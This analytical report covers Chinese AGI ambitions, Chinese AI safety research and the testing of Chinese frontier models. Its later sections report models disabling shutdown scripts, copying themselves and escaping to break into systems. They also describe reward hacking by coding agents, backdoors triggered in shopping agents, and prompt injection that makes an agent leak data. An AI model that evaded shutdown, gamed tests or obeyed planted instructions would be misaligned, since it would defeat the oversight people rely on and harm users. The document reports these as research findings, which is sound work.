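In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT became famous, the Politburo called for China to develop 通用人工智能, which can be translated as "artificial general intelligence". According to *An anon asks the question*, an early 2025 ChinaTalk essay written as a debate between a believer and a sceptic, this was the first time China's top leaders had used the term. The believer argues that everyone was talking about AGI that spring, so the Politburo must have discussed it too.

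A sceptic can point to what followed. A couple of months later, a writer in People's Daily explained the phrase as meaning AI that can do many kinds of task. The industry ministry then included the subject in a funding round that also covered the metaverse. The AI projects aimed to build computing centres with 1,024 GPUs, the chips that train AI models, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000. This seems to me the better evidence, because it shows how the bureaucracy understood its instructions.

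The government's main AI policy since then has been the "AI Plus" plan, which the State Council issued in August 2025. It aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumption and public administration, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. The State Council wants companies to organise themselves around AI from the start and to sell agents as a service. Gong Ke, the sceptic of Western slowdown proposals, said at Davos that the document doesn't mention AGI. In Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*, he says the government understands AGI's importance but puts more emphasis on adoption.

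The next big planning document, the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan of March 2026, does mention AGI. In it, the government pledges to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". The sentence after that covers general-purpose large models separately. Qian points out in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that 通用人工智能, the Chinese term for AGI, can therefore no longer be just a synonym for such models. But the pledge to "explore" sets no deadline, and the plan's executive summary doesn't mention AGI. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", where "AGI-pilled" is slang for convinced that AGI is near and will transform everything.

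### The companies

Company founders are much more explicit. In early 2025, ChinaTalk quoted Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek as saying "Our destination is AGI" and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, as calling AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who founded Zhipu (now also known as Z.ai), said his company was researching superintelligence and "superalignment", which means keeping such systems in line with human intentions. But Robin Li of Baidu considered the most powerful AI of the day far from AGI and said nobody yet knew how to get there.

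Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, went furthest. In February 2025 he called AGI the company's "primary objective", as Fortune (2025) reported. He gave an economic reason. Wages make up about half of the world's GDP, so a machine that could do most human work would create the largest industry on earth. On 24 September 2025 he told Alibaba's annual cloud conference in Hangzhou that AGI now seemed inevitable and was only a beginning. Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* has a full English transcript, in which Wu sets out three stages on the way to artificial superintelligence:

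1. AI learns from humans, by absorbing the text they have written. Wu believes this has brought models close to top human performance in some subjects.
2. AI assists humans by using tools and writing code to finish long tasks. Wu placed the world at this stage.
3. AI surpasses humans. It learns from raw data about the physical world instead of human summaries, builds its own training infrastructure and upgrades its own architecture. Each interaction adjusts the model a little, until it exceeds human ability.

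The author of *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (2025), who was in the audience, thought no major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted superintelligence before.

Believing in AGI doesn't necessarily make an executive worry about it. Wu's third stage is close to the process that Zheng had described two months earlier as a possible route to losing control, but Wu says he is optimistic about how people will coexist with superintelligence. He compares it to electricity and looks forward to agents that work through the night. He doesn't discuss what would happen if such a system stopped following instructions.

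Commercial interest may explain some of this confidence. Alibaba rents out computing power, and in the same speech Wu promoted a three-year plan to spend 380 billion yuan ($52 billion) on AI infrastructure. Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, gave his own account of a self-improvement loop shortly before the company sold shares to the public. Both may still believe what they say, since companies also base their spending on such beliefs.

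Liang gave the most detailed statement from 2026 at a four-hour meeting with investors in May. In 金融界's *梁文锋4小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026), a summary of the leaked record, he compares the route to AGI to a staircase. DeepSeek's step in 2025 was chain of thought, in which a model reasons in writing before it answers, and the step for 2026 is agents. Continual learning comes next. Liang considers it the most important thing AI lacks, because current models can't build up experience as a person does in a job. Once they can, he expects them to take over more human work and speed up AI research by helping to develop better AI. He places robots later in the sequence.

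*DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (EconoTimes, 2026) cautions that DeepSeek hasn't officially confirmed the record. The record's main point isn't in much doubt, though, because a month before the summary circulated, *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reported that Liang repeatedly told investors in May that he was committed to AGI.

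Other developers work on self-improvement without calling it that. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network architectures in two days. In February 2026 MiniMax claimed that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. Qian, who cites both cases, found that neither organisation mentioned recursive self-improvement. She thinks they weren't hiding anything, since automated coding is useful to a software company whatever it believes about AGI.

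Many Chinese developers also mean something fairly modest by AGI. At WAIC in July 2026, Graylin and colleagues found that laboratories defined it as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treated it as one long-term goal among several. People who define AGI this way will probably think first about wages and productivity.

### The scientists

Chinese scientists disagree more about how to build AGI than about whether it is possible. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, calls AGI the "ultimate goal" of AI research. He is often quoted as a sceptic because he says that making present models larger will never produce it, and he compares China's achievements with large language models to climbing Mount Everest when the real goal is the moon. His institute is trying to build AGI by another method, with backing from the city of Beijing and two national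 ministries.

Zhu wants a system that can handle tasks nobody defined in advance, set tasks for itself, and act on built-in values instead of patterns in data. He presents these values as the answer to people's fear of AI. Getting them right would then matter a great deal, because operators have fewer chances to notice a mistake when a machine chooses its own tasks.

In *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) tried to document such doubts systematically for CSET. They collected statements by leading scientists and searched for papers published since 2021, mainly by Chinese authors, that dealt with both general AI and large language models. They found 78 papers, of which 63 were on topic. A specialist picked out 24 of these as examples of work on the models' weaknesses, including poor reasoning, invented facts and a lack of contact with the physical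 world.

The study shows that important people make this criticism and do research on it. It can't show how common the criticism is, since the 24 papers were chosen because they address these weaknesses, and Zhu is an author of six of them. An earlier study of peer-reviewed papers, summarised in CSET's *Summary of "China's Cognitive AI Research"*, concluded that a "broad segment" of credible Chinese scholars takes the pursuit of AGI seriously. Neither study included a survey of when researchers expect AGI.

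Scientists who are more confident in present methods usually still want to add something to them. Tang told interviewers that scaling, or improving models with more data and computing power, could still go much further but didn't guarantee AGI. He thinks human-level AI must be "embodied in the world". Huang Tiejun agrees that scaling will keep working and wants to combine it with robots and models of the brain. Andrew Yao expects large models to remain the foundation for everything that follows, including robots. Gao Wen wrote in People's Daily in February 2025 that the world was in transition from "weak AI to strong AI", so he already expected AI to become strong when he later said that "development is paramount".

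Qian finds that many Chinese scientists and founders expect AI to improve by acting in the physical world and training on the results, whereas the leading American laboratories expect it to improve mainly by writing code and doing research. Learning through physical action would be much slower, because robots have to move real objects. This could give people more time to prepare, but an AI that escaped human control would be more dangerous if it already ran machinery.

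Some objections to language models have become less convincing. One scientist whom Hannas and colleagues quote complained of weak logical reasoning, but by September 2025 Wu could cite models that performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. The same scientist complained that models forget old knowledge when they learn something new. That objection remains more convincing, since in May 2026 Liang still regarded continual learning as the main missing piece.

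### CAICT's ranking

The clearest official example of how expectations affect priorities is a 58-page report on AI safety that CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, published on 24 November 2025. This is the report mentioned earlier that accepts the risk of AGI escaping control but gives it medium-to-low priority. Its authors rank risks by severity, likelihood and technological maturity, with results that Concordia AI summarises:

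| Priority | Kind of risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High | Serious, likely and already present in current systems | None given |
| Medium | Less severe, but likely and based on mature technology | Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries |
| Medium to low | Very severe, but unlikely soon and based on immature technology | Self-awareness and loss of control in AGI |
| Low | Still experimental or limited in reach | Applications at the proof-of-concept stage |

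CAICT therefore ranks losing control of AGI below a chatbot leaking customer data, partly because its second and third criteria overlap. The fact that AGI doesn't exist yet lowers the ranking twice, once because an escape is unlikely in the near term and again because the technology is immature. Multiplying likelihood by harm could produce a very different order, because even a small chance of catastrophe would count for a lot.

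CAICT did recommend long-term monitoring and technical preparation. Its ranking also depends on the state of the technology. Ten months later, TC260 reported that some models, though not AGI, had disabled their own shutdown scripts. If CAICT applied its method to such behaviour now, it would have a strong case for moving at least some loss-of-control risks into the top row.

### Racing to AGI or spreading AI

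Some American analysts believe that China is racing the United States to AGI. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* treats the rise of DeepSeek as confirmation of this and attributes the goal to the national government as well as to companies. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, from October 2025, makes the fullest case. It argues that the party wants both breakthroughs, which free China from foreign technology, and wide adoption, which brings in money and political support. By this reasoning, an adoption plan like AI Plus isn't evidence that the party lacks interest in AGI.

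That last point is fair, but the argument relies on generous readings. The passages Jamestown quotes from AI Plus are about large models and agents. The June 2025 industry ministry meeting it cites discussed general-purpose large models (通用大模型), which the Five-Year Plan distinguishes from AGI. If every policy on large models counts as AGI policy, it is hard to imagine what evidence could count against the theory. Jamestown's local examples are stronger. In April 2025, for instance, Shanghai announced a programme that divided AGI research into subfields such as embodied and brain-inspired intelligence.

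ChinaTalk sided with the sceptic in its staged debate because it found no national AGI project and no sign that senior officials expected AGI soon. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* similarly describes Chinese developers as competing over efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines, with Liang and Wu as exceptions. In The Wire China, a commentator goes further, arguing that the real race is between American companies, which use fear of Chinese AGI to justify it.

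Much of this disagreement comes from the word "race", which implies both a goal and urgency. There is good evidence that several Chinese companies, some state-funded laboratories and, since March 2026, the central government have AGI as a goal, but much less evidence that the government is in a hurry. A government that expected AGI within a few years would probably concentrate chips and researchers in a few projects, and Beijing had not done so when ChinaTalk looked in early 2025.

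### How much do chips explain?

Limited computing power may explain the emphasis on applications. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American laboratories had ten to a hundred times more computing power, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. A company without enough computing power for huge experiments has good reason to sell cheap and useful products instead. It also has reason to prefer theories of AGI in which chips matter less and robots matter more, since China is very good at making robots. Qian suspects that this has influenced Chinese thinking, along with sincere belief.

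The explanation fits companies best. In Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*, Liang calls computing power the biggest constraint and says DeepSeek plans to build its own large clusters, which suggests he would scale up if he could.

Limited access to chips explains the scientists' views less well. Zhang Bo was working on embodied AI in the 1980s, and Zhu founded his institute in 2020, two years before the US restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. It also doesn't fully explain the government's choices. ChinaTalk's sceptic cites an estimate that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several very large clusters, but spread them across many small and often underused ones. China's workforce is also shrinking, so the government would want AI in factories even if chips were unlimited.

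### What changed in 2026

Some of the sceptic's evidence from early 2025 is now out of date. Apart from DeepSeek, no major Chinese start-up was then valued above $3.3 billion. DeepSeek had no outside investors, and Forbes estimated its value at between $1 billion and $10 billion. By July 2026 DeepSeek had raised money at a valuation of about $52 billion while telling investors that AGI came before profit. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* estimates that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has narrowed from more than a year to two or three months. Caixin Global's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026) had warned in January that the gap with America's closed models might widen.

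Official documents now also give officials reason to take human-level AI seriously. The Five-Year Plan lists AGI as something to explore, and in September TC260 wrote that AI was showing signs of improving itself.

Daily business has changed less. Sixth Tone's *At World AI Forum, Four Signs China's AI Industry Is Growing Up* describes a conference in July 2026 where many companies seemed more concerned with making AI cheaper to run than with building the most powerful model. Robots filled a floor, and large technology firms demonstrated agents that search a company's documents and write reports. But agents can also write code, which AI development depends on, so a Chinese developer could make a lot of progress towards automated AI research while aiming only to sell better software.

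## How much technical AI safety research is done in China, and on what?

Researchers in China publish far more on AI safety than they did three years ago. Concordia AI, which keeps a public database of these papers, counted an average of six a month from about April to October 2023 and nearly 15 a month over the next half-year in its spring report, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). By mid-2026 the database was growing by 50 to 60 papers a month, according to podcast host Nathan Labenz in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*. Labenz calls this a more than tenfold rise because he puts the 2023 figure at a couple of papers a month, but using Concordia's figure of six, the rise is eight- to tenfold.

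These numbers cover only papers about frontier AI. Counting every paper on making AI reliable or secure would give a much larger total, and China's share of it could be quite different.

### How to count a safety paper

The easiest way to count safety papers is a keyword search, but it picks up a lot of irrelevant work. "Alignment" can also mean matching pictures with their captions, and a search for *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security", brings in ordinary cybersecurity. A classifier, often a language model, usually does better because it sorts papers by topic using their titles and abstracts.

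Classifiers also mislabel papers, and because safety papers are rare, even a low error rate can distort the count. If 200 of 10,000 AI papers concern safety, a classifier that finds 180 of them and wrongly accepts 1 per cent of the other 9,800 will count 278 safety papers, about a third of which are about something else. These false positives inflate China's count in particular, because a country that publishes more AI papers overall will have more of them wrongly accepted.

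Concordia avoids some of this by using strict criteria. It collects papers and preprints (papers posted before peer review) with a substantial contribution from Chinese authors, and keeps only those that study large models or AI for scientific research. It includes work on misuse and resistance to attack, but not on military AI or protecting model weights from theft. Concordia says this gives it a clearly defined set of papers but excludes many relevant ones on smaller models.

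It is also hard to decide which papers are Chinese. One database contains 64,325 AI publications that Chinese and American researchers wrote together between 2010 and 2021, according to *AI entanglements*, a report from MERICS, where Arcesati works. Sorting papers by the employer's nationality doesn't solve the problem either. Concordia's 2024 list of Chinese safety groups included a team at Microsoft Research Asia, which belongs to an American company, and a ByteDance team whose safety researchers worked in the United States.

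An invented example shows how much these choices matter. Imagine that researchers around the world publish 100 safety papers in a month:

| Authors | Papers on smaller models | Papers on frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese only | 24 | 12 |
| American only | 8 | 30 |
| Chinese and American | 4 | 6 |
| From other countries | 4 | 12 |
| Total | 40 | 60 |

Of the 100 papers, 46 have a Chinese author and 48 have an American author. Of the 60 that are frontier papers, 18 (30 per cent) have a Chinese author, half the American number. China's share of the frontier papers falls to 25 per cent if each country gets half credit for a joint paper, and to 20 per cent if joint papers count for neither country. Estimates of China's share of the world's safety research based on these papers could therefore range from a fifth to nearly half, depending on which papers are included and how joint papers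 are counted.

### China compared with the United States

We have no good like-for-like comparison of how many frontier safety papers China and the United States produce. Labenz asked chatbots how many such papers appear each month in the United States or the English-speaking world, and they gave him a range from 50 to a few hundred. He concludes that the Americans are ahead by some multiple, but less than tenfold. That is plausible, but the low end of the range would put the two countries level, and chatbots are a poor source for a number nobody has properly counted.

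The figures for AI research as a whole are much firmer. China now publishes more AI research than the United States, Britain and the European Union combined (Mosheim, *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined*). The underlying study, by Daniel Hook of the research technology company Digital Science, used a database of publications from 2000 to 2024 (Ellis, 2025, *New report shows China dominates in AI research*).

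Together, these figures suggest that frontier safety makes up a smaller share of AI research in China than in the United States. Even at the bottom of the chatbots' range, China would have the same number of safety papers as the United States but a much larger total of AI papers. The two sources count different kinds of publication, though, so an exact ratio would be unreliable.

The lack of a denominator also weakens a common argument based on the growing number of Chinese research papers. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment cited that growth, along with public statements and government documents, as evidence that China shares Western concern about extreme risks. But research on large models of every kind has expanded since ChatGPT appeared, so the number of safety papers would have risen steeply even if researchers' priorities had not changed.

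### The groups

Concordia identified 11 key research groups in 2024. To qualify, a group needed at least one researcher who appeared among the last two or three authors on at least three frontier safety papers, since senior scientists who guide a project are usually listed last. The previous list, from October 2023, had 13. The number fell because Concordia had raised its standard for inclusion, even though the monthly count of papers more than doubled.

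Most of the groups are at universities in Beijing and Shanghai. The table gives examples of work that Concordia described in 2024, including some by teams outside the 11.

| Institution | Examples of its research |
|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Questions on biological, chemical and cyber misuse; whether safety training still works when a request is written as code |
| Peking University | Smaller models that correct stronger ones; hidden flaws in agents |
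| Tsinghua University | Attacks on models through altered images; attacks on groups of agents |
| Fudan University | Removing knowledge from models; safe use of software tools |
| Tianjin University | Tests for power-seeking and self-awareness; whether values carry over between languages |
| Microsoft Research Asia | Misuse of AI in chemistry; written rules to guide a model's answers |

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has produced about one in ten of the papers in Concordia's database, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*. If that share still held in mid-2026, the laboratory was publishing five or six frontier safety papers a month. It has a dedicated safety programme and released a safety platform called Shu'an (书安) in 2026.

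Concordia tried to assess the quality of the research, which paper counts don't measure, by looking at the senior researchers' records. In eight of the 11 groups, at least one senior researcher had won or come close to a best-paper award at a leading conference, or ranked in the top 2 per cent of scientists in their field by citations. Concordia infers that their safety work is probably good too, though it admits that such measures are incomplete and out of date. The awards and citations show that able people had entered AI safety by 2024, but most of a senior scientist's citations will be for older work on other subjects.

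### The topics

In 2024, alignment was the most common subject and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, was the rarest. The count for interpretability was low partly because Concordia excluded papers on small models, which researchers often study because they are easier to analyze. Interpretability research has grown since then. Labenz cites two Chinese papers on it from March 2026 alone, and AI Safety in China featured it that spring alongside work on the security of agents.

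One of the March papers, *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models*, criticizes existing methods for training a model to behave acceptably while neglecting what it represents internally. A model trained this way could comply on the surface but fail in rare situations that its makers never tested. Yao raised the same worry when he predicted that intelligent models would deceive people. An earlier study at Peking University suggests how researchers might investigate it. Researchers there found that they could read "belief statuses" from a model's internal activity with a linear decoder, which computes a weighted sum of the activations of many artificial neurons. If such readings are accurate, a researcher could compare what a model represents as true with what it tells the user.

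Oversight of AI systems more capable than their supervisors is a newer research subject in China. Such oversight is difficult because people can't reliably check work they don't understand. Concordia AI described Chinese efforts in 2024 as preliminary and mentioned Yang Yaodong of Peking University, who had worked on having a weaker model correct a stronger one. Its *AI Safety in China #19* reported further papers on the problem in early 2025, under the name "superalignment". Later issues featured research on AI deception, safer protein models and more realistic tests. These reports show that Chinese researchers work on these subjects, but not how many do.

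### Three lines of work

Researchers at Peking University and WeChat AI, a team at Tencent, studied backdoors in AI agents. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that an attacker plants in a model, for instance by tampering with its training data. The model behaves normally until it encounters a trigger the attacker chose, such as a particular word in a request. The researchers tried several kinds of backdoor on agents that shop online and use software tools, with substantial success. An agent may be harder to check for backdoors than a chatbot, because it takes many steps that its user never sees. A user who asks for running shoes and gets a reasonable pair has no reason to suspect that the agent would always have picked that brand.

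Another group studied models that control robots by turning camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements. In November 2025 it showed that altered inputs could make these models fail. Six months later it proposed a remedy called STRONG-VLA, which trains a model first to cope with disturbed inputs and then to perform its actual tasks. The researchers found that much of the resistance gained in the first stage survived the second. Labenz, who summarises both papers, considers the subject more characteristic of China than the others he looked at, because Chinese developers are so interested in robots.

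Alibaba's Qwen team published a study of reward hacking in June 2026, which Colville discusses in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*. Reward hacking happens when a model finds a way to score well on a task without doing it properly. For example, a coding agent rewarded for passing a set of tests might learn to exploit a gap in them instead of fixing the program. The Qwen team looked for a reliable way to reward coding agents and concluded that no single method is enough. It called reward hacking an "inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective". Even if a developer keeps closing gaps, a model under continued training will tend to find the ones that remain. Other Chinese companies have the same problem, and in October Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered DeepSeek's attempts to reduce it.

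Alibaba has good commercial reason to do this research, regardless of any concern about catastrophe, because customers won't pay for a coding agent that cheats. The work on backdoors likewise protects shoppers and the companies that serve them. Both could still help prevent a disaster, because an agent that exploits a faulty test today might exploit a faulty safeguard later. But the number of papers on these subjects is very weak evidence of how many researchers fear losing control of AI.

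Some Chinese studies do deal directly with that fear. In December 2024, for example, a Chinese group reported that some existing models could copy themselves without human help.

A count of papers also misses work that nobody has posted. At an event near WAIC in July 2026, Labenz saw a presentation about "mixture of experts" models, which send each request to a few of their many specialised parts. The speaker proposed concentrating dangerous knowledge in certain parts, which a developer could then switch off or remove. This could be valuable for open-weight models, because nobody could reactivate a part that the developer had removed before release. No paper has appeared, though, so other researchers can't check whether the method works or how much useful ability the model loses.

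### Money and jobs

The largest institutions that do safety research in China are state-backed, and safety is only one of their tasks, so their total budgets are a poor guide to what they spend on it. Paper counts are a poor guide too, because a benchmark that two students build in a term counts the same as a project that takes a laboratory a year.

ChinaTalk argues that independent safety research in China has "basically no money". It estimates that Western donors give between $250 million and $600 million a year to AI safety, and expects more than $1 billion by 2027, when shareholders in Anthropic and OpenAI may have new fortunes to give away. China has no equivalent funding, although *Forbes* counts 539 billionaires there. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States. About $2 billion of the Chinese total went to scientific research,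 several times ChinaTalk's estimate of Western giving to AI safety. The difficulty of getting money to an unusual cause is therefore a bigger problem than a lack of money.

The law explains much of that difficulty. Under the 2016 Charity Law, charities must register, accept government supervision and work under the party's leadership. Companies supply 77 per cent of donations, and most of the money goes to causes that officials already approve of, such as health and education. Another 2016 law requires foreign nonprofits, including any that wanted to fund safety research in Beijing, to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner. The public security authorities oversee them.

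This affects the questions people can study. In the West, a young researcher can join a small nonprofit and spend years on an idea that no government or company cares about. According to ChinaTalk, China has few jobs outside a badly funded doctoral track, and worrying about AI is "more of a hobby". Labenz found that mainly professors with conventional academic careers were doing the work. One who had published extensively on AI safety told him that colleagues did not compare their estimates of the probability of doom over lunch, and asked whether Americans really did.

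An exception may be emerging at Tsinghua, whose College of AI opened a safety hub in July 2026. Labenz attended the launch and heard that the money came from neither the government nor the university, so he assumes it was philanthropic. One of the five founding board members is a European professor who is moving to Beijing. The hub plans to host foreign researchers and to pay for its students to spend time at similar centres abroad. Speakers named Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI as models.

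Companies employ safety researchers too, but it is hard to tell how many. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (August 2026) described a new unit that ranks alongside the company's main AI and product divisions. But the unit grew out of a data team, and most of its reported work is finding, generating, cleaning and checking training data. Counting its whole staff as safety researchers would badly overstate ByteDance's safety research effort.

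Companies also don't necessarily apply their safety research to their own products, or let outsiders see whether they do. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 of 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba and ByteDance, though the companies may have run other tests in private.

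## How are Chinese frontier models tested, and what do their developers do about the risks?

Chinese developers publish so few safety results that outsiders depend mainly on tests by state-backed institutions, Concordia AI and foreign governments. In 2024 Concordia AI noted that Chinese testers were starting to test for dangerous abilities, such as power-seeking and chemical or biological misuse, in addition to toxicity, bias and forbidden content.

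### CAICT's tests

CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, published its first full results on coding models in November 2025. It tested 15 open-source models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu on writing code from a description, rewriting existing code and explaining code. Concordia AI reports that non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts at writing code from a description, and that 9.5 per cent of the outputs could do real harm without changes. The models refused less than 40 per cent of the time against more advanced tricks to get round safeguards. They resisted 53.7 per cent of requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes. CAICT rated two of the models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable".

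Working attack code doesn't guarantee a successful attack. Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two other institutions built PACEbench, a harder test in which a model must work out which of several machines is vulnerable, chain several exploits and get past real defences. The seven frontier models they tested could exploit some single flaws but did much worse against several machines at once, and none got past a defence such as a web application firewall. The researchers concluded in 2025 that such models did not yet pose a significant threat in real cyberattacks. That may have been true of those seven models, but in July 2026 escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face.

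CAICT's tests are voluntary, so a company that expects to do badly can decline to take part. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), companies register their models, and CAICT tests them in June and July, then issues certificates and publicises the results. CAICT has tended to leave the names of models out of its published results, so a customer may learn that some models are unsafe but not which ones.

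In February 2026 CAICT released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Benchmark. The original version covered content, resistance to attack and safety in applications. The new version adds "frontier safety", which includes self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, along with tests for agents and for sectors such as energy and finance. AI Safety in China considers it the most comprehensive overhaul so far, but it is unclear how much of it CAICT will use. In 2025 CAICT published results only for hallucinations and coding, and the tests it announced for the first half of 2026 included only some of the new categories.

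The first results of 2026 covered agents that run on users' own devices. These agents seldom produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. This is roughly what one would expect from developers who have spent years preparing chatbots for the content tests that the CAC requires before release.

CAICT has published less about weapons. Its president, Yu Xiaohui, warned at WAIC in 2025 that people could misuse advanced AI in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear fields. Yet CAICT's 58-page safety report, published four months later, didn't discuss the subject, which surprised Concordia.

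### Standards for agents

Much of the recent pressure for agent standards came from OpenClaw, an open-source agent that spread quickly in China in early 2026. On 5 February the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database that some versions were risky. In mid-March the national cybersecurity emergency team added that hidden instructions on a web page could make the agent leak data, and that the agent might misread what its user wanted. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", named after the agent's mascot. Posts about the manual passed a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu.

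TC260 drafted a practice guide on how to install, configure, use and remove OpenClaw. On 20 March, while the warnings were still coming, it announced its AI safety working group, which Zhou Bowen chairs. Until then, most of its AI safety work had gone to a group that also dealt with quantum computing. At the first meeting on 31 March, Zhou asked members to anticipate frontier risks and explore ways for countries to recognise each other's test results.

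TC260 published its priorities for 2026 four days later:

- grading AI applications by their security needs
- assessing how mature an organisation's AI security is
- services that imitate human interaction
- agent safety
- guardrails for AI systems
- data security and personal information

None of these mentions weapons. Loss of control would fit under agents or guardrails, if the drafters choose to put it there.

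China was already drafting a national standard on security frameworks for agents and an industry standard for the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to outside tools. AI Safety in China expects the OpenClaw episode to speed up this work. The planned mandatory national standard on agent safety matters more because companies would have to follow it. Its effect on catastrophic risk will depend on what it tests. Requiring activity logs and limited permissions would prevent many accidents, but testers can only find out whether an agent will deceive its operator or disable a stop control by giving it long tasks in a realistic environment and watching what it does. The standard would also need to cover agents that a company uses only internally, since the break-outs that TC260 described happened before release.

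It is also unclear who would do the testing. According to The Straits Times, Chinese standards let developers commission safety assessments from third parties, and anticipate that outside bodies and security researchers will audit open models. Unlike Anthropic, China has not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies.

### The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework

In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, the most thorough Chinese method for handling dangerous abilities. It guides developers of general-purpose models through identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing the model and evaluating the result, as well as mitigation and governance.

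A developer starts with seven areas of severe risk: cyberattack, biological and chemical harm, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research by AI, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. Each area has two thresholds. The red line marks an outcome that nobody should tolerate. The yellow line is an early warning, set where a model begins to show abilities that could lead to that outcome.

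The developer then considers the model's abilities together with the environment in which it will run and the source of the threat, which might be a criminal or the model itself. If tests showed that a model could correct mistakes in laboratory work with viruses as well as a specialist can, that alone would be a warning sign. How close the model is to the red line would depend on whether someone who wants to start an outbreak could get hold of it, and on how much of the remaining work that person could do. The developer uses this assessment to place the model in one of three zones.

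| Zone | Assessment | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Manageable risk | Deploy as usual and keep monitoring |
| Yellow | Early warning reached | Strengthen safeguards and restrict deployment |
| Red | Intolerable threshold crossed | Suspend development, deployment or both |

The laboratory and Concordia also published a technical report applying the method to 18 Chinese and foreign models. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattack or uncontrolled AI research. Most models were in the green zone for self-replication and deception, but some reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, were in the yellow zone. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion because they influenced people effectively. The testers could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical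 risks, and said that a firmer conclusion would need more detailed study of how an attack might unfold.

The biological and chemical result is the most important, even though it is the least certain. In 2025, three leading developers outside China also could not rule out that their new models could help someone make biological weapons, and they added safeguards before release. The Chinese framework recommends much the same for models in the yellow zone. But the Shanghai AI Laboratory mostly tested other companies' models, and it cannot make those companies act. No Chinese law specifies who would order a suspension if a model reached the red zone. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed letting the State Council suspend AI technologies that pose extreme risks, under strict conditions to prevent abuse.

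AI Frontiers saw the framework and its tests as a big step forward because Chinese evaluators had previously done little work on deception or weapons. The laboratory ran some tests with Inspect, software from the British AI Security Institute, so foreigners should find its methods fairly easy to follow. But AI Frontiers still judged this work far less mature than similar American and British work.

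The laboratory has continued to update its tests. AI45Lab's list of framework documents, *Publications*, includes a later safety report, F1.5, with a table of model results and recommendations for deployment. An update to the technical report also examined agents that interacted on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found that interacting there might not make them less safe.

### The Risk Monitoring Platform

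In late 2025 Concordia launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform to track how risks change over time. It covers 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and four kinds of risk. For each kind, benchmarks give a model a Capability Score, which measures what it could do or help someone do, and a Safety Score, which measures how well it refuses harmful requests, resists tricks or behaves honestly. The platform's Risk Index reflects both scores. A model that could provide a lot of information about pathogens but refuses nearly every dangerous question can therefore have a lower index than a weaker model that answers them all.

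Concordia also identifies a "Risk Pareto Frontier", the set of models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. If model A scores 80 for capability and 60 for safety, model B scores 70 for both, and model C scores 60 and 40, then B is off the frontier because A is more capable and less safe. C is on it, despite being the least capable, because neither of the others is less safe. In the first report, covering the third quarter of 2025, most models on the frontier were reasoning models. They were much more capable than other models but only about as safe.

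Concordia AI found that the highest Risk Index reached by any model had risen in all four domains over the previous year.

| Domain | Rise in the highest index | Examples from the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 31% | The best score on a set of hacking challenges went from 25 to 40 |
| Biology | 38% | Four models beat human experts at troubleshooting laboratory protocols; on one test only 15% of models refused more than 80% of harmful requests |
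| Chemistry | 17% | 30% of models refused more than 80% of harmful requests |
| Loss of control | 50% | 30% of models scored below 50 points on a test of honesty |

These figures are for the riskiest models, so a typical model could have changed much less. Results also varied within each country. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed at low risk throughout, and only these two families consistently scored above 80 for resisting attempts to bypass their safeguards. But loss-of-control risk rose sharply for Grok, from the American company xAI. Among the Chinese families, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax had early peaks in cyber, biological and chemical risk and then improved, while biological risk rose steeply for Tencent's Hunyuan.

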